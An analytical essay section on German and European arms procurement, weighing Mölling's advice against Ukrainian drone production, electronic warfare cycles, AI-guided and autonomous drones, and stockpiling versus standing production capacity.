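Buying off the shelf means buying a finished product instead of developing a new one. In *What Future European Defence and Technological Industrial Basis (EDTIB) Do We Want/Need*, Schütte objects that Germany has mostly bought to fill urgent gaps, at the expense of longer-term plans for Europe's arms industry. When Germany buys an American aircraft, the money does not pay European engineers to design the next one, so Germany may have to import that too. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, also sees a structural tension in procurement between buying faster and keeping the ability to innovate.

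Mölling concedes most of this in his own reports. Hellmonds and colleagues write that the rush for finished products had slowed joint European procurement and development, and that such national purchases, along with purchases from outside the EU, weaken European projects. But they add that in many cases only suppliers outside the EU could deliver quickly enough. Mölling and Hellmonds give the example of Germany's purchase of American F-35s, which they report caused disappointment in France. In their report, they recommend large European development programmes with as many countries as possible, even though they list the delays and cost overruns of earlier ones, such as the A400M transport aircraft and the NH90 helicopter.

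Six months later Mölling sounded less patient, writing with Schütz in the memo that joint European projects were proving too cumbersome now that industry had to grow quickly. As in their 2023 paper, they prioritized improving existing weapons without giving up the big projects. These priorities are reasonable if Russia could attack around 2030, but they leave the industry of the 2040s with less money and fewer experienced designers.

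The objection applies mainly to imports, and proven weapons can also be made at home. When Germany orders more Leopard tanks, it buys off the shelf and keeps a German production line busy. Imports can also support local industry if the contract includes maintenance or local production, as some of the South Korean offers to eastern Europe do. Mölling's advice would be stronger if it made such terms a condition of urgent purchases from abroad.

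According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Munich Security Report 2026 Signals Drones as a European Capability Priority*, European governments promise to buy European but in practice depend on suppliers from elsewhere. This dependence may be easier to reduce for small drones than for fighter aircraft, because a new company needs far less money to enter the market, but the drones still contain imported parts.

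### EDINA IV and the European market

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's report *EDINA IV*, written shortly before Germany's February 2025 election, opens with a warning that Europe is rebuilding its defences while its leading governments are weak. It covers more than twenty countries and calls the years from 2025 to 2030 "crunch time".

The boldest industrial proposal in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Crunch Time* is to treat all NATO countries equally in the European arms market for ten years. Its summary criticises rules that shut out major producers such as Britain, Norway and Türkiye. Equal treatment would answer the question about Türkiye that Mölling and Hellmonds had left open. But the summary names no author, and Mölling's work on the earlier reports is not enough to credit him with the idea.

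In 2025 Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, made a related proposal for a common defence market with joint financing, open to willing countries, including Britain. Members would be forbidden to favour their own companies over those of other members, as Mölling and Hellmonds found the core countries doing. Governments have been slower to open the market. Hüther reported that talks on British participation in SAFE, the EU's €150 billion programme of defence loans, had failed so far.

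Mölling spent eight months at the Bertelsmann Stiftung during the same period. His early 2025 article with Major does not discuss factories. The 2026 "plan B" piece mentions industry only as "industrial staying power", one item in a list of things that European forces should make work together.

### Ukraine as a producer

Mölling and Schütz's 2024 memo did not discuss Ukraine's own factories, although bringing them into European production would fit their case for speed and volume. Mölling's article with Major came closer to the subject, because a Ukraine that provides security for others will need an arms industry that outlasts the war. In *Scaling Innovation*, written for the DGAP, Rácz and Ogryzko (2026) argue in detail for combining Ukrainian designs and experience with European money and mass production.

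Rácz and Ogryzko write that Ukraine uses only about 55 per cent of its capacity to make weapons. At full use, they say, the same plants could raise output by roughly 80 per cent without additional investment. Using this spare capacity should also be faster than setting up a new production line, for which Mölling and Schütz had allowed at least two years in *Preventing the Next War*. But the estimate assumes that the plants can find the workers and parts, and that Russian missiles don't hit the plants.

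Ukraine could spend €60 billion of a €90 billion EU loan on defence equipment, according to SIEPS (2026), a Swedish research institute. The EU's own defence industry programme, EDIP, has only €1.5 billion, so much depends on how member states use their SAFE loans. Rácz and Ogryzko report that fifteen states had included joint projects with Ukraine in their plans by February 2026. No state has to do so, and many would rather support their own companies, some of which see Ukrainian firms as rivals.

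In December 2025 the German government presented a ten-point plan for joint ventures, development and production with Ukraine, particularly in fields such as drone defence where Ukrainian companies have more experience. *Long-range drones for Ukraine*, an article from a website critical of German foreign policy, also reports a later agreement to share data from the war. German companies are also active in Ukraine, where the drone maker Helsing is testing its HX-2 attack drone in combat. These efforts give Germany access to Ukrainian experience, but a plan and a combat test are still some way from mass production.

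Ukraine's 2022 export ban was a further obstacle. Rácz and Ogryzko explain that it required weapons made in Ukraine with SAFE money to stay there. A joint factory there could help arm Ukraine, but it could not supply the Bundeswehr unless Kyiv lifted the ban. Ukrainian companies registered in an EU country had more freedom, which is a good reason to build some of the joint factories in Germany.

German factories could not simply copy Ukrainian products, though. Ukrainian soldiers attach explosives to FPV drones by hand, and Rácz and Ogryzko report that dozens of them suffer serious injuries every month. No European army would accept that in peacetime. A version with a safe fuse and factory-fitted explosives would cost more and need more testing, but Germany could store it and train with it.

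## Rapid redesign, electronic warfare and AI

Radios, software and tactics at the Ukrainian front change within months, so manufacturers that can make thousands of drones a month also have to know which version to make. This complicates Mölling's advice that armies buy proven weapons in bulk.

### Mölling's own statements

A limited search of Mölling's papers and interviews found no statement on AI-guided weapons, jamming or innovation cycles, and no proposal to pay for drone production capacity instead of a stock of drones. His November 2023 paper with Schütz mentions small drones but neither AI nor electronic warfare. While at DGAP, he called in stern's podcast "Ukraine – die Lage" for weapons that would let Ukrainian soldiers fight from a distance, according to Aussiedlerbote's undated report *Security expert Mölling calls for better protection for Ukrainian soldiers*. Both drones and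 artillery allow this, so he was calling for range and protection more than for any one technology.

The June 2026 "plan B" piece in Maisuradze and Taylor's collection comes closer to the subject by calling for European forces to connect their digital systems, including those for targeting. The emphasis has shifted modestly since 2023, from the number of weapons towards the links between them. This call does not amount to an endorsement of AI-aided targeting.

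*Ethisch und einsatzfähig* (2022), an earlier paper from his former institute, DGAP, argued that Germany's future contribution to European security depends on whether the Bundeswehr can make effective use of AI, satellite links and other new technologies. It also found German thinking on the subject stuck in conceptual, institutional and ethical silos. Mölling was deputy director of DGAP's research institute at the time, but that role alone doesn't show that he shared these conclusions.

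### One turn of the innovation cycle

A tank costs several million dollars, but an attacker can knock one out with five drones priced at no more than $3,000 apiece, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025), an interview with the Ukrainian electronic warfare officer Major Viktor Kordon. Because the five drones cost $15,000 or less in total, the attacker can afford to keep trying, which gives the tank's crew a strong reason to carry a jammer.

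The cycle starts with an FPV drone that its pilot steers by radio. The defenders work out which frequencies it uses and fit their vehicles with jammers for that band. The attackers then move to another frequency, or install a radio that hops between many. The jammer now has to spread the same power over a wider band. In the earlier example, the jammer had a hundredfold advantage over the pilot. If the band becomes ten times as wide, only a tenth of the noise falls on the pilot's channel, and the advantage drops to tenfold. That may still break the link, but the jammer's range will be shorter. The defenders can add power, though a stronger transmitter is heavier and easier for the enemy to locate.

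The attackers may eventually switch from radio to fibre-optic cable. The defenders then have to stop the drones physically, with nets over supply roads, shotguns or other drones that ram them.

Onboard guidance is the other way to counter jamming. The pilot flies by radio until the target is in view and marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone from there. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, during which jamming the pilot's commands has no effect. The defenders can respond with smoke, camouflage and decoys that confuse the camera. The attackers may then add a thermal camera or retrain the software on new images, and the defenders have to adapt again.

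Satellite navigation has gone through a similar contest. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) draw eight lessons from the battlefield. According to the summary that PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted, Russia's improved navigation hardware forced a shift to spoofing and to corrupted data packets that overload the receiver. They conclude that adaptability and good management of the radio spectrum now matter more than powerful, centralised jammers.

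The advantage can change sides quickly. In February 2025 a Russian Telegram channel complained that Ukrainians completely controlled the sky near Pokrovsk and that Russian troops could not move more than three kilometres past the town of Selidove. Europäische Sicherheit & Technik's *Der Elektromagnetische Kampf in der Ukraine* (2025) quotes the post to show how far firepower had come to dominate movement. By August, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that new Russian drones and tactics were helping Russian forces advance on key towns, partly by hitting targets behind the Ukrainian front line. The two sources aren't directly comparable, because one is a complaint about a single sector and the other assesses a wider campaign, but the six months between them fit the pace of change that Ukrainian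 and Western observers describe.

According to ntv's *Russland hat die Masse, die Ukraine das Entwicklungstempo* (2026), Russia has more soldiers, more tanks and larger factories, but Ukraine repeatedly gets innovations to the front sooner. Germany would therefore be wrong to copy only half of the Ukrainian model. In *Innovations- und Adaptionsfähigkeit als Schlüssel zum militärischen Erfolg*, a study from the Bundeswehr's staff college, Nannt and Remmel (2024) had already called the ability to innovate and adapt the key to military success.

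### What the AI decides

People use "AI drone" for several quite different things, and the differences matter for both law and procurement.

Software for the last stretch of flight takes over the steering after the pilot has chosen the target. A simple version stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked, looks for the same pattern in each new frame, and corrects the course to keep that pattern in the centre. It doesn't need to identify the object as a tank. It can lose the target behind a tree or drift onto a similar shape nearby.

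Other programs sort data but do not control weapons. Hartpunkt's *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026) reports that Ukraine and NATO are developing two such AI models, one meant to forecast enemy drone attacks and the other to help plan artillery fire. An officer can ignore a poor forecast, but tired staff under time pressure may stop checking the forecasts.

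The operators of a weapon that selects its own target give it an area and a description of what to attack. The software then searches the area, picks a particular vehicle or person and strikes without anyone approving that choice.

The last step, releasing weapons, is much riskier than sorting. Suppose a program examines 1,000 objects, ten of which are enemy vehicles. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly marks one per cent of the other 990, which gives nine correct marks and about ten false ones. A list of about 19 objects is a great help to an analyst who would otherwise have to look at all 1,000. But if the same program released weapons, more than half of its attacks would hit the wrong thing.

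Both sides have now reportedly crossed this line. In June 2026 a Ukrainian arms manufacturer claimed that drones had attacked soldiers on their own in a trial near Bakhmut, according to ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). The claim needs some caution because the manufacturer benefits from appearing ahead of its rivals. Two months later, Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, reported that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians near Zaporizhzhia in July had determined its own course of action. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because an autonomous strike can look exactly the same on video as one where a pilot chose the target and software flew only the final seconds.

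Kostiuk and colleagues reach a more sober overall finding, that armies in Ukraine have used AI mainly to support people and much less to make decisions on its own. This is fairly good news for a government that wants AI in its forces soon, because the most common uses are also the easiest to reconcile with human control.

### AI-guided drones beside simple ones

Until the summer of 2025, AI-guided drones had made little visible difference to the totals. Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drohnenkrieg in der Ukraine*, found that mass production of advanced systems was still limited at that point, despite high hopes for AI, while simple FPV drones were having a clear effect. Capaul, writing in July 2025, cites an estimate that drones caused about 70 per cent of both sides' personnel losses. He also cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of about 1.3 million small drones made and delivered to the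 forces in 2024, well below Kiorri's total for all drones that year. If advanced models were still scarce, simple ones must have caused most of the losses attributed to drones.

Accounts from 2026 describe a larger role for AI. In June, in an interview with Niemeyer (2026), *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg*, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner credited AI with helping Ukraine hold the front and hit distant Russian oil export sites. He saw a new phase of the war beginning. In November, Fuchs (2026) reported in *KI am Schlachtfeld* that the drones both armies use in huge numbers increasingly fly with the help of AI.

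That shows AI spreading, but not how many of Ukraine's hits are due to it. Over the same period, Ukraine also built more drones, trained more pilots and improved its tactics. A speaker in RUSI's undated podcast *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes some of Ukraine's recent success to better use of drones, but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. Euronews' *Die Bundeswehr und der Drohnenkrieg* (2026) likewise argues that the Bundeswehr needs more than new technology. These arguments give more support to Mölling's interest in forces that can work together than to a race for the most advanced drone.

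Whether guidance is worth its price depends on how often it turns a miss into a hit. Suppose one in five simple drones hits its target under jamming, compared with three in five guided ones. An army then needs five simple drones per hit, or fewer than two guided ones, so guidance saves money as long as a guided drone costs less than three times as much as a simple one. If trained pilots are scarce, guidance can be worth an even higher price, because each hit takes fewer flights. An army still has good reason to keep both types, since simple drones might hit nearly as often where there is little jamming, and would then be the better buy.

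### Bulk buying when designs age

Kiorri's figure of three to six months per round of drone development seems to be a strong argument against bulk purchases. At that pace, four to eight generations would pass during a two-year production lead. The consultant Nikolaus Lang of the BCG Henderson Institute told Euronews (2026) that it is hard to buy millions of drones that will be obsolete in 12 months, which would mean only two generations over the same period.

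The table also shows how many drones an army would have to replace each month to keep a stock of 60,000 up to date.

| Life of a design | Generations in two years | Replacements per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 20,000 |
| 6 months | 4 | 10,000 |
| 12 months | 2 | 5,000 |

The calculation overstates the problem with Mölling's advice. His two years were the time needed to set up a production line for tanks or missiles, and small drones made from commercial parts need less. A new generation of drones may also differ from the last only in its radio, and the older drones still work wherever the enemy isn't jamming their frequency. Artillery shells become outdated much more slowly. His case for proven weapons is therefore strong for ammunition and spare parts but weak for large stockpiles of FPV drones.

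A warehouse of 60,000 drones would be empty within a week at the 9,000 a day that Tollast gives for Ukraine's supply. The stock only has to last until factories can deliver more drones, which should be the current model. An army could therefore buy a modest stock for training and the first days of a war, and pay companies to keep a production line ready to build the rest.

Replaceable parts would make the stock cheaper to maintain. Suppose a drone costs €1,000, of which the radio, camera and computer account for €250. Replacing all 60,000 drones twice a year would cost €120 million, while replacing only the electronics would cost €30 million. A software update could cost even less. But a drone built for radio may be too weak to lift a spool of cable, so the army would have to require spare lifting power from the start. The production line also needs its own store of motors and chips.

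The Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones, which General Michael Vetter discussed with Locker and Brink (2026) in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*. If the system lets the army fit a new radio or guidance program to drones from several makers, the army won't have to wait for each company to update its product. But if Bundeswehr approval takes a year, the system could add another delay.

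Mölling and Hellmonds called for spare industrial capacity, and Mölling and Schütz called for small, steady improvements to existing weapons. Both ideas would suit drones, but Mölling and his co-authors proposed them for the arms industry as a whole, where a design can stay in production for decades.

Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) deal more directly with the speed of drone development. They interviewed soldiers, officials and civilians about Ukraine's drone industry, and recommend a permanent system of joint ventures, regular liaison between civilians and the military, and binding defence contracts in return for Ukrainian expertise. The liaison is perhaps the most useful of these for rapid redesign, because a company that hears about a problem six months late can't fix it in time. The contracts would need careful drafting. If they fix the quantity and price but leave the design open,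 a company can invest in its factory and still change the radio halfway through the order.
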